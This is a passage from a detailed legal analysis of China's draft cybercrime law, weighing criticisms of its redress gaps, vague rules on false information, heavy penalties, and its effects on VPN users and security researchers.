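| Measure | Who decides | Redress stated in the draft | Existing rules on fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction after a failed identity check (article 16) | The company | Objection, prompt review, restoration | The same, plus reasons and instructions for appealing |
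| Ending service to a suspect card, account or line (article 38) | The police, who ask the company to act | None | Reasons and a right to petition when internet firms restrict accounts at police request |
| Emergency freeze after a victim's report (article 38) | The police, under separate state rules | None | Prompt unfreezing; separate rules must provide remedies |
| Blacklist (article 57) | The "relevant authorities" | None | Written notice, a time limit and a right to appeal |

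The need for speed is a good reason for some of these powers. Stolen money can pass through several accounts within minutes, and a bank that waited for a court order would usually find the account empty. That justifies acting before a court order, but it doesn't explain why article 38 sets no limit on how long the police can keep a phone line cut off, or why nobody has to tell its owner.

In a case reported by the Chinese magazine Caixin, a freeze on a man's bank cards hurt him far more than his 10 days in detention. In August 2023 the man, from Sichuan, whom the magazine calls Luo Ye, let a stranger move 20,000 yuan through his bank card for a fee of 1,200 yuan. The money came from scams, and the police detained him. On his release he found all his bank cards frozen, and for a time his employer could not pay in his wages, according to Qin (2024), in *New Regulations on Telecom Fraud*. Luo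 missed debt payments and faced five years of restrictions. He never received a formal notice of the penalty and did not know whether he could appeal, according to Caixin's *China Fleshes Out Telecom Fraud Rules to Ensure Punishments Fit the Crime* (2024).

The authorities have since dealt with some of these problems. Xinhua's *China to enforce tougher measures against telecom fraud* (2024) reported that the police ministry and three other national agencies had issued new rules on penalties for fraud and related offences, in force since December 1, 2024. According to Caixin, restrictions can last up to three years after a criminal conviction, and up to two years for people who illegally trade or habitually lend accounts. Officials must give written reasons, state how long the penalty lasts and explain how to appeal. People under restrictions can keep one phone card that was not involved in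 the fraud and can still make essential payments.

Article 57 contains none of these protections, and Human Rights Watch's criticism is strongest here. The authorities could blacklist a person and order companies to limit that person's existing cards and accounts or refuse new ones, with no stated time limit and no procedure for removal. Officials might follow the 2024 rules for someone who rented out a bank account. But the blacklist would also cover people punished for fake social media accounts or unregistered changes to an internet line, and the 2024 rules were not written for those cases.

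The draft would let the authorities blacklist only people whom the police had already punished under the same article, a safeguard that Human Rights Watch does not mention. Some earlier lists were broader. Fujian province's 2019 trial rules on "bad credit" phone users covered people whom the police merely suspected and the registered owners of the phones involved. A person could contest the original fine or detention in court, but the draft does not specify that the blacklisting would end if they won.

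National limits on blacklists would do little to restrict penalties under Article 57, because the article would give them a legal basis. China's economic planning agency says in *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）》的说明* (2025) that public bodies may not impose credit penalties beyond a national list of 14 measures unless a law, a regulation or central policy allows it.

General complaint procedures would fill only some of the gaps. Under the telecom regulator's 2016 rules, a phone company must answer a customer's complaint within 15 days, and a customer who is still unhappy can ask an official body to mediate. Mediation may correct a company's mistake, but the mediator cannot overrule the police. If the police freeze money as part of a criminal investigation, Chinese courts will not hear an administrative lawsuit over it, so the owner has to complain to the police and then to prosecutors. The legislature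 could improve matters considerably by copying article 32 of the fraud law into the draft and applying it to police cut-offs and the blacklist as well.

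## What conduct and speech would it forbid, and how would it punish them?

Most of the 15 articles in the draft's third chapter, on "governance of the cybercrime ecosystem", forbid people to supply offenders with servers, staff, advertising or ways to move money. A smaller group restricts what people may publish, and Human Rights Watch's objection to vague offences applies most strongly to these. Suppliers would usually break the rules only if they knew about the offence they were helping, but the main rules on publishing have no such condition.

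### Help for criminals

A gang that sells shares in an imaginary company through a fake investment app would buy most of what it needs from other people. The draft would reach nearly all of them:

| What the gang buys | Article | Must the supplier know of the offence? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers of likely investors | 22 | No, if the sale of the data is itself illegal |
| Recruitment, training and documents for staff | 23 | Yes |
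| A server, and a programmer to build and maintain the app | 19 | Yes |
| A digital signature or download page for the app | 31 | No, if the app is illegal |
| Advertisements | 19 and 29 | Yes under 19; under 29, anyone who places advertising must run checks |
| People who steer victims into a chat group | 30 | Yes |
| Cash withdrawals, sham online sales or virtual currency transfers | 26 | Yes |
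| A buyer for stolen data or online game items | 21 | Yes |

Article 20 covers money flowing in the other direction, such as when a shop helps finance a gambling site by knowingly buying advertising space on it.

The knowledge requirement protects many ordinary businesses. A cloud company that unwittingly rents a server to the gang does not break article 19, though it would have separate duties to look for crime on its service. Article 26 likewise applies only to people who move money for others and know that it came from an offence, so it does not ban every virtual currency transfer.

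But this requirement is looser than the Criminal Law's. To convict someone of aiding network crime, prosecutors must show that the helper knew of a crime and that the circumstances were serious. Under the draft, knowing of an administrative offence is enough, and the draft would create many of those. If the police decide that a blogger is publishing false information, which article 28 forbids, a friend who knows this and keeps hosting the blog could break article 19. A reader who sends the blogger money could break article 20, which ends with a ban on any other "economic support". The ministry probably had gambling and fraud in mind, but it did not limit the wording to them.

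Courts have also made knowledge easier to prove. Judicial rules from 2019 let them infer it from signs such as an abnormal price or a supplier carrying on after a regulator's warning. Xie Tiantian, a researcher at Renmin University, argues in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视* (2026) that courts drifted towards a cruder test, treating knowledge as proven if the defendant had supplied a bank card and fraud money had gone into it. The legal scholars Yu Gaizhi and Chen Bowen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服*, also count unclear findings of knowledge among the offence's main problems. Xie believes the authorities have recently pulled back. Under the draft, though, the police would draw the inference themselves, with no prosecutor or judge to check it first, so the cruder test could easily return.

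A few suppliers would be liable regardless of what they knew. Article 32 would ban offering add-on software that a platform has not authorised and that disrupts its service or makes trading unfair to users. The ministry presumably had ticket-grabbing plug-ins in mind, but an ad blocker might also count. Under article 30, anyone who hands a chat group to a new administrator would have to register the change and announce it. Someone who hands over a neighbourhood group about parking without doing so could break this rule, although they could point to the article's opening words, which concern help for cybercrime.

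### False information, good customs and paid deletion

Article 28 lists five ways of "disrupting network order" by publishing information. Two are fairly clear: hacking a computer system in order to post, and faking comments or likes with bulk software or large numbers of other people's accounts. The other three are much broader. Item 1 covers publishing false information, item 4 covers trying to earn money from traffic or advertising by publishing information contrary to "public order and good customs" (公序良俗) "and so on", and item 5 covers other acts that fake traffic or disrupt network order.

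None of these three items mentions what the person knew, so someone who honestly repeats a wrong casualty figure has still published false information. Under item 4, the information can even be true. Chinese courts use "public order and good customs" in civil cases, for instance to cancel a contract, and the phrase is flexible because judges need it to cover situations that legislators did not foresee. That flexibility makes it a poor basis for detaining people, who need to know beforehand what they may publish. The reference to income protects most ordinary users, who earn nothing from their posts, but independent journalists often depend on advertising or traffic payments.

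The article's opening words leave unclear whether the police must show harm. They could mean that a false post is an offence only if it disrupts network order, or that the five acts listed count as disruption in themselves. Article 59 gives some support to the second reading, because it uses the same phrase for breaches of every article from 19 to 33, including the illegal sale of personal data. Even under the first reading, a post that provoked a wave of angry comments might be enough, because the draft doesn't define network order.

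Honest publishers would have some protection under the Administrative Punishment Law, which governs fines and similar penalties in every field. Under that law, the authorities may not punish people who can prove that they were not at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. A careful reporter could use this defence, but proving it might mean naming a confidential source.

Article 27 forbids taking payment to delete, block or bury online information. It would apply to a fixer who takes money from a restaurant and bribes a moderator to remove complaints about food poisoning. The ban can protect speech, because companies have good reason to pay to have true complaints removed. Under judicial rules from 2013, prosecutors can already charge people who sell deletions with illegal business operations once their gains reach 20,000 yuan. The draft sets no minimum and makes no exception for unlawful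 material, so it could also apply to a lawyer who bills a client for getting stolen intimate photographs taken down. It would not affect deletions that the authorities order, since nobody pays for those.

Article 33 bans fake sales and reviews, and false claims for coupons or subsidies. Its wording on damage to a company's reputation seems to cover only faked reviews and similar tricks, so an honest complaint should be safe. But the article ends with a catch-all clause on "other" acts that disrupt normal business online. The catch-all clauses in Articles 20 and 30 apply only to people who know about an offence, while those in Articles 28 and 33 have no such limit.

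Article 50, in the draft's fourth chapter, protects minors. It bans luring children into crime, bullying them online, making or possessing sexual material about them, and revealing sealed juvenile records or the identity of minors in criminal cases. Its last clause is less precise, covering any other online conduct that harms minors' physical or mental health. Officials could stretch that to include fiction or sexual health advice they considered unsuitable for teenagers.

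### What the police can punish already

Police already detain and fine people for false posts under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which the legislature revised in June 2025. The vagueness of certain offences was one of the issues in that revision, according to NPC Observer's *June–August 2025* (2025). The old article on rumours punished "spreading rumours" and mentioned intent only for other ways of disturbing public order. The new version, article 29 in the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), begins with "deliberately spreading rumors". It took effect on January 1, 2026, and thirty days later the police ministry published the draft cybercrime law, which leaves out "deliberately".

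The draft would also be much harsher:

| | Rumours under the punishments law (article 29) | False information under the draft (articles 28 and 59) |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Deliberate | Not mentioned |
| Usual penalty | 5 to 10 days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $145) | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $72,500) if illegal gains are below 50,000 yuan |
| Milder cases | Up to 5 days' detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan | No separate range |
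| Serious cases | No separate range | Up to 15 days' detention as well |

The existing law is stricter on detention, which is the usual penalty even without serious circumstances, but the draft's maximum fine would be 500 times as high. Article 66 of the draft says that the police should apply the punishments law to conduct that violates that law, so ordinary rumours might still draw the lower fines. But when one act breaks several laws, the Administrative Punishment Law requires officials to use the higher fine. The legislature would need to settle which rule prevails.

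The Criminal Law covers the most serious cases. Article 291-1 allows up to seven years in prison for false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies, but only if the person invented the report or knew it was false, and it seriously disturbed social order. The offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" is much vaguer. In 2013 the top court and top prosecutors extended it to false information online that causes serious public disorder. They also said a defamatory post could become criminal once it had 5,000 views or 500 reposts. The punishments law has its own, milder version of "picking quarrels", so police can use the charge without going to court.

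The Cybersecurity Law, too, forbids spreading false information "to disturb the economic and social order", but in 2016 the legislature left the punishment to other statutes. More rules on rumours may follow from a separate 60-article draft on cyberbullying, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in July 2026, according to *Draft law unveiled to combat cyberbullying* (Cao, 2026). That draft covers concentrated or sustained attacks through insults and rumours.

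The police ministry could have narrowed article 28 with a sentence like those in the guidance on online abuse that it proposed with the top court and top prosecutors in 2023. Under that proposal, Xinmin Weekly reported, people who exposed wrongdoing online would not be guilty of defamation unless they had made up the facts or knowingly spread made-up ones. Criticism would not count as an insult just because it was one-sided or overheated.

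### The vagueness objection in practice

In many of the rumour cases that Chinese police publicise, the punishment is easy to defend. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2025) printed a list of cases from that spring, including a 48-year-old man who invented three deaths in a Xinjiang earthquake and a 25-year-old man who invented casualties from a chimney fire in Sichuan. The police said both wanted attention or followers. In October 2025 a man surnamed Pan posted that an earthquake in Yunnan had killed four people and injured 24. He admitted making this up, and the police fined him 300 yuan, according to the state-run news site Huanqiu. Article 28 would plainly cover all three men, as the old law already did.

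Posts that are partly true are harder to judge. In April 2026 Huanqiu carried a notice about a user surnamed Li, who had written that the Jiefangbei district of Chongqing had banned commercial photography and that special police were arresting people there. The authorities called this a rumour and punished Li. But according to the same notice, a 2025 order forbade photographers to pester tourists or occupy public space for long periods, and staff would move offenders on. Li had described a partial restriction as a ban. A newspaper would correct such an error, but under the draft the police could treat it as false information without asking whether Li had misunderstood the order.

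A reporter could face similar trouble for covering pollution. In June 2025, after floods washed mining waste into a river in Guangxi, tests found abnormal levels of antimony, a toxic metal. People downstream in Guangdong posted that the water in Zhaoqing and Yunfu was undrinkable. Huanqiu's *今日辟谣(2025年6月27日)* (2025), a daily list of debunked rumours, labelled this false because both cities had announced that their water met the standard. The cities had also declared an environmental emergency and increased testing.

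If a local journalist had reported the same claim on the word of two waterworks employees, using an account that earned 3,000 yuan from advertising that month, the police could rely on the cities' announcements to call the report false under article 28(1). They wouldn't have to show that the journalist doubted it. The fine could reach 500,000 yuan, and regulators could close the journalist's website. If later tests proved the report right, the police could still argue under item 4 that alarming people for advertising money was against good customs. The draft doesn't rule out that argument, though it ought to fail.

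In both cases the authorities decided what was true about their own work. Internet regulators used the same method in 2024 when they exposed false claims about public policy. One post said that foreign firms managed nearly all of China's social insurance funds, and the regulators checked it with the department responsible, according to Xuancheng Public Security Bureau's *公开曝光！累计处置10859个* (2024). An agency often knows the facts best, but it has an interest in the answer when someone accuses it of hiding something, and article 28 doesn't require an independent check.

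The best-known example of the danger is Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan. On December 30, 2019, Li told former classmates in a WeChat group that seven people had caught SARS. The police made him sign a reprimand for making untrue statements that had disturbed social order. The disease turned out to be a new one, later named Covid-19, so his message was inaccurate, but it was still a useful warning. Within weeks, an article on the Supreme People's Court's social media account suggested that the public might have been better off believing such rumours. Li died of the disease in February 2020, and the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand in March. Under a rule that prohibits any false statement, his mistake about the name of the virus would have been enough to punish him.

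Police and courts also punish political opinion. Chen Bing, a retiree in Anhui province, received three years in prison for "picking quarrels" after writing political commentary on WeChat and reposting other material critical of national policies and leaders, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC). The government imprisoned Chen without the cybercrime draft, but the draft would give the police an easier way to punish such writers, who could lose their savings and their websites without a trial.

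So the vagueness objection is sound for article 28 and for the open-ended clauses in articles 33 and 50. It is weaker for most of the rules on suppliers, although those rules could also make people who help a writer liable. Human Rights Watch says the chapter risks "criminalizing" the work of journalists and human rights defenders. The chapter would create administrative rather than criminal offences, but the distinction may matter little to someone detained for 15 days.

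### The penalties

The draft's main penalties are in articles 57 to 61, and article 62 adds a record of the offence. In the table, "gains" means illegal gains.

| Article | Who is liable | Fine | Detention of up to 15 days | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | People and organisations that break the real-name rules (articles 11–13) | 1 to 10 times gains; up to 200,000 yuan if gains are below 20,000 | In serious cases | Confiscation; blacklist |
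| 58 | People and organisations dealing in restricted tools, including circumvention tools, or disrupting the national network identity service | 1 to 10 times gains; up to 500,000 yuan if gains are below 50,000 | In serious cases | Confiscation |
| 59 | People and organisations that break articles 19–33 | Same as article 58 | In serious cases | Suspension of business; closure of websites or apps; loss of licences |
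| 60 | Service providers that neglect their duties | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; 500,000 to 5 million in serious cases, plus 10,000 to 200,000 for responsible staff | No | Correction order; warning; in serious cases, suspension, closure or loss of licences |
| 61 | People and organisations that harm minors (article 50) | Up to 200,000 yuan; in serious cases up to 500,000 or 10 times gains | Optional in serious cases | None |
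| 62 | Anyone punished by regulators or police under the draft | None | No | Entry in a credit file |

Under article 59, the maximum fine can be a larger multiple of a smaller gain. Someone who earned 30,000 yuan by faking product reviews falls below the 50,000 yuan threshold and could be fined up to 500,000 yuan, nearly 17 times the gain. Someone who earned 80,000 yuan would have to pay between 80,000 and 800,000. Officials would also confiscate the gains, because the Administrative Punishment Law generally requires it, although article 59 doesn't mention confiscation. Like article 57, it doesn't provide for a warning for a first offence.

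Human Rights Watch writes that "serious" violations could bring fines of up to 5 million yuan and 15 days in detention. The 5 million figure comes from article 60, which applies only to service providers and does not allow detention, though readers may take it as the penalty for an individual. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on Law on Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* also attaches the figure to providers. Article 59 allows higher fines, and a money launderer who gained 800,000 yuan could owe 8 million under it. Nie mistakenly writes that articles 57 to 61 "uniformly" allow detention.

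The draft does not define a serious case. The police might borrow the ministry's 2018 guidance on the punishments law, which the Beijing police have published. It treats a case as serious if, for example, the offender repeats an offence within a year, plays a leading part, or acts during an emergency or a major event. A false post could therefore count as serious because it appeared during a Communist Party congress. This supports Nie's warning that the police could use detention to remove troublemakers at sensitive times. The guidance also covers people whom prosecutors could have charged but let off because the crime was minor.

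Article 141 of the revised punishments law also applies to detention under other statutes, so that law would govern the procedure for detention under the draft. The police would have to tell people the planned penalty and the reasons for it, listen to their defence, and find some evidence beyond a confession. People facing a fine of 4,000 yuan or more have a right to a hearing, but most adults facing detention do not. The police hold a hearing for them only if they think one is necessary and the case is complicated or has a major social impact.

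Nie also fears "fiscal policing", in which local governments short of money use the fines to raise revenue. Article 135 of the punishments law requires the police to hand all fines to the treasury and forbids any link between fines and police budgets. That should weaken a police station's incentive to impose fines, but it does less to deter a city government that controls both the local treasury and the police.

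Officials who abuse their powers would face disciplinary action under article 65, or prosecution in serious cases. Victims of cybercrime could sue people whose breaches contributed to their losses, and prosecutors could bring public-interest lawsuits against service providers that harmed many people.

### The credit file

Article 62 would require regulators and police to enter penalties in "credit files" (信用档案), in line with other laws and regulations. These files are the records of breaches that Chinese authorities keep on people and companies. An entry is separate from the blacklist in article 57. The clause would cover companies as well as people, although Human Rights Watch describes the files as those "of individuals", words the draft doesn't use. Entries would also be mandatory, whereas Human Rights Watch says that the article "allows" officials to make them.

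The consequences would depend on those other rules. Article 62 doesn't say how long an entry lasts, who may see it or how to remove it. A bank might refuse someone a loan because of an entry, or an agency might deny them a licence, but only if another rule let it see the entry and act on it.

This is in tension with the legislature's recent decision to reduce the lasting effects of minor offences. Since January 2026 the police have had to seal records of offences under the punishments law, so that, as China Daily put it, a fine or detention for a fight no longer follows a person for life. Agencies handling cases can still see the records, as can bodies that state rules allow to search them. The draft doesn't say whether sealing would cover penalties under the cybercrime law. If it didn't, a fine for an inaccurate post would stay on a person's record even though a penalty for punching a neighbour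 could be sealed.

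## What would change for VPNs and for people who look for security flaws?

The draft regulates tools as well as conduct. Its rules could affect people who use or supply VPNs and people who test software and networks for security flaws. Existing law already restricts both groups, but the draft would add much larger fines and new duties for companies. It would also give the police a power to ban tools, and they could use that power narrowly or very widely.

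### VPNs under existing law

A VPN (virtual private network) encrypts a user's internet traffic and sends it through another server. Anyone watching the connection sees that server's address instead of the site the user is visiting. Companies use VPNs to let employees reach office files from home. In mainland China, people also use them to get past the Great Firewall, which blocks Google, WhatsApp, the BBC and many other foreign services.

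Chinese law requires international connections to run over state-licensed channels, but it does not forbid VPNs as such. Article 6 of a 1996 State Council regulation requires computers in China to connect to foreign networks through licensed telecom companies, as Lam (2019) explains, and forbids anyone to build, offer or use another route. A multinational's Shanghai office can lawfully lease an international line from a state-owned carrier for its own staff, but a student who pays for an unapproved VPN app breaks the regulation. Even with approved VPNs, the authorities can see which sites people visit, Batke and Edelson (2026) write in *Behind the Great Firewall*.

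The student could argue that using a VPN doesn't break the regulation, because the 1998 rules for applying it define an international "channel" as a physical one, and a VPN runs over the same cables as all other traffic. This argument rarely stops the police from fining users. They can order a user to disconnect, give a warning, impose a fine of up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,200) and confiscate any illegal gains.

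The confiscation can cost far more than the fine. In 2023 it emerged that police in Chengde, near Beijing, had taken 1.058 million yuan from a programmer who worked remotely for a foreign company. They treated his pay as illegal gains because he had used a VPN for the work. Batke and Edelson write in *IV. Evading the Locknet* that penalties on that scale are "extremely rare" and that most people who get around the censorship never suffer serious harm. But they add that the punishments are somewhat arbitrary, so nobody can judge the risk with confidence.

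VPN sellers risk prison. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years for running a VPN business without a licence. Sentences in such cases depend on the seller's proceeds and the income that telecom carriers lost, according to CBL's *China VPN & Computer Crimes Laws*, a translation of the judicial guidelines.

### How often do the police punish users?

China publishes no national count of penalties for using VPNs. Global Voices' *Chinese authorities go after citizens for using VPNs, skirting online censorship* (2019) reports that a man in Shaoguan, Guangdong, had to pay 1,000 yuan in December 2018 for setting up and using one. When police in Hunan punished a man who had visited foreign pornography sites, Sixth Tone (2020) described action against individual users as "relatively rare". Programmer DD's *Is VPN Use Really Punished?* reports that a blogger checked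 Zhejiang province's online records for the last 12 days of August 2020 and found one penalty, which officials had revoked as an error, though that period is too short to prove much.

In March 2026, police in two cities in Hubei published penalties against individual users. One man had to pay 200 yuan for visiting TikTok and X. The other had to pay 500 yuan after ten officers raided his home. Parete suggests in *No Scaling the Wall in Hubei* that the authorities may be shifting from targeting sellers to targeting ordinary users, and HRIC calls the cases a trend. Two small fines are weak evidence of a trend, because police elsewhere had been imposing similar fines since at least 2018.

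There are better signs of a wider crackdown on access itself. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* describes a campaign that began in early April 2026, in which several departments apparently worked together to impose tougher technical restrictions. The account rests on users' reports and leaked documents. If it is right, the government has been able to tighten the Great Firewall considerably without the cybercrime law, and scrapping the draft would not lift those restrictions.

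The number of people affected is uncertain. Parete cites an estimate of up to 90 million VPN users, about 8 percent of those online. Batke and Edelson think the share is in the low single digits. They studied leaked traffic reports from Xinjiang for the first seven months of 2023 and calculated that at least 0.4 percent of the region's people used a VPN each day to reach blocked foreign services. All foreign traffic averaged about 4 percent of the total. That 4 percent is a weak upper limit on the share of people using VPNs, because someone who checks foreign news for five minutes a day uses little data. Batke and Edelson also acknowledge that fear of the police reduces VPN use more in Xinjiang than elsewhere. But even 2 percent of China's 1.1 billion internet users would be 22 million people. The police could not fine them all, so under any ban on use they would have to choose whom to pursue.

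### Which tools would the draft restrict?

The draft names VPNs only once, in a rule for companies that rent out servers. Several other provisions could reach them:

| Provision | What it targets | Does it cover ordinary use? | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(3) | Address-switching tools and the like | Yes | Only to dodge registration checks and open accounts in bulk |
| Article 14(4) | Automatic switching of network addresses in bulk | Yes | "Illegally" |
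| Article 14(6) | Other tools made for online offences or able to evade supervision | Yes | "Illegally"; officials must designate the tool |
| Article 15(2) | Software that fakes a location | No | Suppliers may offer it if they register it and its users |
| Article 39(2) | VPNs on rented servers | No; hosts must find and block them | "Illegally established" |
| Article 44(3) | Tools that help others reach blocked foreign information | No | "In violation of state rules" |

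Most of the draft's article 14 covers equipment for phone fraud, such as devices that control hundreds of phone cards, software that disguises a caller's number, and fake base stations that push text messages to nearby phones. Article 14 of the 2022 fraud law has a similar list, which ends with other equipment used for fraud and similar offences. The draft's last item is broader because it adds tools "having the function of evading supervision systems" (具有规避监管制度功能), whether or not anyone has used them for fraud.

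A VPN could easily fit that description. Nie argues that "supervision" in Chinese legal usage includes both real-name registration and the filtering done by the Great Firewall. On this reading, a VPN would be illegal because of what it can do, and the police would not have to prove that its user intended a crime. Nie concludes that VPNs and end-to-end encrypted messaging apps, whose operators cannot read the messages, would be strictly prohibited. Nie adds that the draft has no exemption for companies that need secure links to their foreign offices.

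The wording does not go that far. Item 6 covers only tools that provincial or national police, together with the telecom, broadcasting and other regulators, have designated. Article 14 forbids people to make, sell, provide or use the listed tools "illegally", which leaves room for lawful use. Article 39's phrase "illegally established" likewise implies that some VPNs are legal. A company that leases an approved line would probably have little to fear. The choice Nie describes, between legal risk and a channel the state can monitor, already exists under the 1996 regulation, but the draft would raise the penalty for taking the legal risk.

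Nie's claim about encrypted messaging is even weaker. No article bans encryption, and article 51 requires companies to help the police with decryption, which implies that encrypted services will remain. Officials could still designate a particular app if they decided that its secrecy evaded supervision.

But these limits would do little to protect someone who uses an unapproved VPN. The word "illegally" would not help them, because the 1996 regulation already makes that use illegal. Their only protection would be the need for a designation, and the draft sets no test for one beyond the broad wording of item 6. It does not require officials to publish their decisions or hear objections, and it leaves open whether a designation in one province would apply in another. If the police designated unapproved VPNs as a class, a user could face up to 15 days in detention, which the 1996 regulation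 does not allow, and a fine more than 30 times that regulation's maximum. The draft would not ban VPNs when it took effect, but officials could ban them later without the legislature's approval.

### Registering buyers

Article 15 is milder and would let suppliers make and sell some tools if they file them with the police, telecom and other regulators and record the real identities of buyers and users. It covers software that fakes a location, tools that control many accounts or devices at once, and tools that can enter or control computer systems. Officials could add other tools that criminals might use on a large scale.

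The rule on fake locations is probably aimed at apps that make a phone report the wrong position, which some employees use to clock in at work from home. A VPN can also make its user appear to be in another city. Officials might therefore allow some VPNs under article 15 if the supplier kept a list of its users. Keeping a list would suit a company selling a lawful service to offices, but it would defeat the purpose of a VPN for anyone who wanted privacy from the state.

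Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate keeps closer to the text than Nie. He describes article 15 as a control on tools that make people harder to trace, and article 44 as a ban on producing, selling or providing the means to reach blocked foreign content. On his reading, suppliers face most of the new risk. The narrower reading in Caixin, that the law targets criminals' suppliers, fits most of article 14 but not article 44, under which helping a neighbour read a foreign newspaper could be an offence even if nobody had lost any money.

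### Blocking information from abroad

The first paragraph of article 44 would put the Cyberspace Administration of China in charge of coordinating other departments and network operators to block illegal information from outside the country. Nie says this would turn the Great Firewall's operations into formal law. But those operations have had a basis in statute since 2017, because article 50 of the original Cybersecurity Law required the authorities to have prohibited information from abroad blocked. Human Rights Watch makes the more careful claim that the draft would embed existing prohibitions in cybercrime law.

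The second paragraph instead requires network operators to block domain names, network addresses, accounts, lines and apps that they find people using for offences, and to report them to the police and other authorities. These may be entirely domestic, such as a phone line in Wuhan rented by a fraud gang. Human Rights Watch combines the two paragraphs in one sentence, which makes it seem that operators must report foreign information to the police. Under the draft's wording, an operator that blocked a BBC article would not have to report it.

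Under the draft law, selling an unapproved VPN would be an offence, so a messaging company that found a customer advertising one would have to block the account and tell the police. Article 39 would require hosting and cloud companies to look for illegal VPNs on their servers, and they could be fined for failing to do so. From the outside, an illegal VPN can look much like the one a small exporter uses to connect two warehouses, so a cautious cloud company might demand proof that a customer's VPN was lawful, or refuse to host any.

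Under a new ban in the third paragraph of article 44, nobody may make, sell or provide equipment, software, tools, lines or services that help others get or spread the blocked information, if this breaks state rules. The paragraph doesn't mention using such a tool oneself, so a woman who reads foreign news through a VPN would not break article 44. She might break it if she installed the same VPN on her father's phone, even for free. Nie thinks the ban would also cover people who write tutorials. It might, if the police counted a tutorial as a "service", but written advice fits the list less well than software does.

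The ban applies to information that the authorities have blocked "in accordance with law", but the government publishes no list of what it blocks or why. The Great Firewall also blocks entire websites, even ones like Wikipedia where most pages are harmless. Someone accused of helping a student read about organic chemistry could argue that the page was never illegal information, but would have no published order to challenge.

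The cybercrime draft would write into statute a broader form of an existing ban on supplying circumvention tools, with the police among its enforcers. Verdict reported that a 2021 draft regulation on data security proposed a "cross-border data security gateway" to block information from abroad, and a ban on supplying tools for bypassing it. The State Council dropped the gateway from the final version, in force since January 2025, but kept a ban on supplying tools made specifically to break or evade the state's technical measures against risks from cross-border data.

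The ministry's explanatory note gives no reason for article 44's ban on helping people reach blocked foreign information, and it mentions neither VPNs nor the blocking itself. Criminals do use VPNs to hide from the police, but article 19 would already punish those who knowingly supply VPNs to criminals. Human Rights Watch's objection is particularly strong here because article 44 restricts access to information without requiring any link to fraud or another crime.

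### Testing for security flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use a program or network in ways its owner did not intend, such as reading other customers' records. Researchers often find vulnerabilities by examining software on their own computers. In a penetration test, they attack a live network, normally with the owner's agreement, to see whether a real intruder could get in.

Chinese law sorts networks into five protection levels according to the harm that damage to them would cause. Damage to a level 1 network would affect only particular people or organisations, while damage to a level 5 network would do exceptionally serious harm to national security. A small shop's website might be at level 1 or 2. Many banking and government systems are at level 3.

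Article 25 would forbid anyone to probe a network for vulnerabilities or carry out a penetration test without permission. For a network at level 3 or above, a tester could get approval from the provincial police or internet regulator, or from national authorities. For levels 1 and 2, approval from city authorities would be enough. At every level, a tester could instead get permission from the network's owner or industry regulator. A bank could therefore invite a security company to test its systems without asking the state for approval, though Nie calls this a strict approval regime.

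The bank would still have to involve the police, because the draft requires lawful testers to notify police at the county level or above at least five working days before they start. A 2021 State Council regulation already has a similar permission rule for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The draft would extend the permission rule to every network, including the shop's website, and add the police notice.

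The notice period of five working days could cause serious difficulties. Suppose a hospital discovers on a Friday evening that someone is stealing patient files. Its engineers close one hole and want to check at once for others. Article 25 makes no exception for emergencies or for staff testing their own employer's network, so they would have to wait until the following weekend unless another law or administrative regulation allowed them to start sooner. Software companies that test automatically every time they change a program would face the same problem many times a day. The draft doesn't specify whether one notice could cover a year of tests.

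The notice would also discourage the amateur researchers on whom many large companies rely. Chinese internet companies run programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws and pay them for useful findings. An open invitation would presumably count as the owner's authorisation. But a student who noticed something odd on a shopping site would have to tell the police before looking further, and many students would choose not to investigate.

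Articles 45 and 46 would add duties for the security industry. Companies that sell vulnerability checks or penetration tests would have to file with their city's police and train and manage their staff. Security companies would also have to give the police the network addresses and domain names they test from. Platforms that recruit many outside testers for a client would have to check the client's authorisation documents. The last item of article 46 would require providers of security products and services to promptly report "major threat intelligence" and program samples to the police and the internet regulator.

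### Who learns about a flaw first?

Nie's most serious charge is that the state wants to monopolise the discovery of security flaws. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, called a zero-day, is valuable to spies because no one has fixed it. Nie argues that the advance notice in article 25 would give the Chinese state "first access" to such flaws, which it could use for espionage or surveillance.

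A notice sent five days before a test would identify the tester and the network, but it couldn't include the findings. The police could ask for those afterwards, but article 25 doesn't require testers to hand them over. Article 46's duty to report major threat intelligence supports Nie's argument better. The draft doesn't define "major threat intelligence", so the police might say that it includes a serious unpatched flaw.

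The state already learns about many flaws early under the 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued jointly. Makers of software and network equipment must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry's database within two days of learning about it. The information also goes to a police notification centre and China's national computer emergency team. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before the maker fixes it, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. During major state events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish.

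In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a small program used inside a huge number of websites and business systems, and told the American foundation that maintains it. This would be good practice in most countries, but China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

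Article 24 of the draft would strengthen these rules. It forbids people to discover, collect or publish product vulnerabilities "in violation of state rules", which chiefly means the rules of 2021. Those rules do not require researchers to get permission before examining a product, although Nie describes the article as a ban on unauthorised discovery. Someone who takes apart a home router would not break article 24 by finding a flaw, but could by publishing it too early. They would then face the same maximum fine as a money launderer with small gains, and possibly detention. The article also forbids spreading the designs, network plans or core source code of important information systems if this could endanger security. A researcher who used such material to show that a government database was unsafe could be punished even if every detail was accurate.

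### The case for permission

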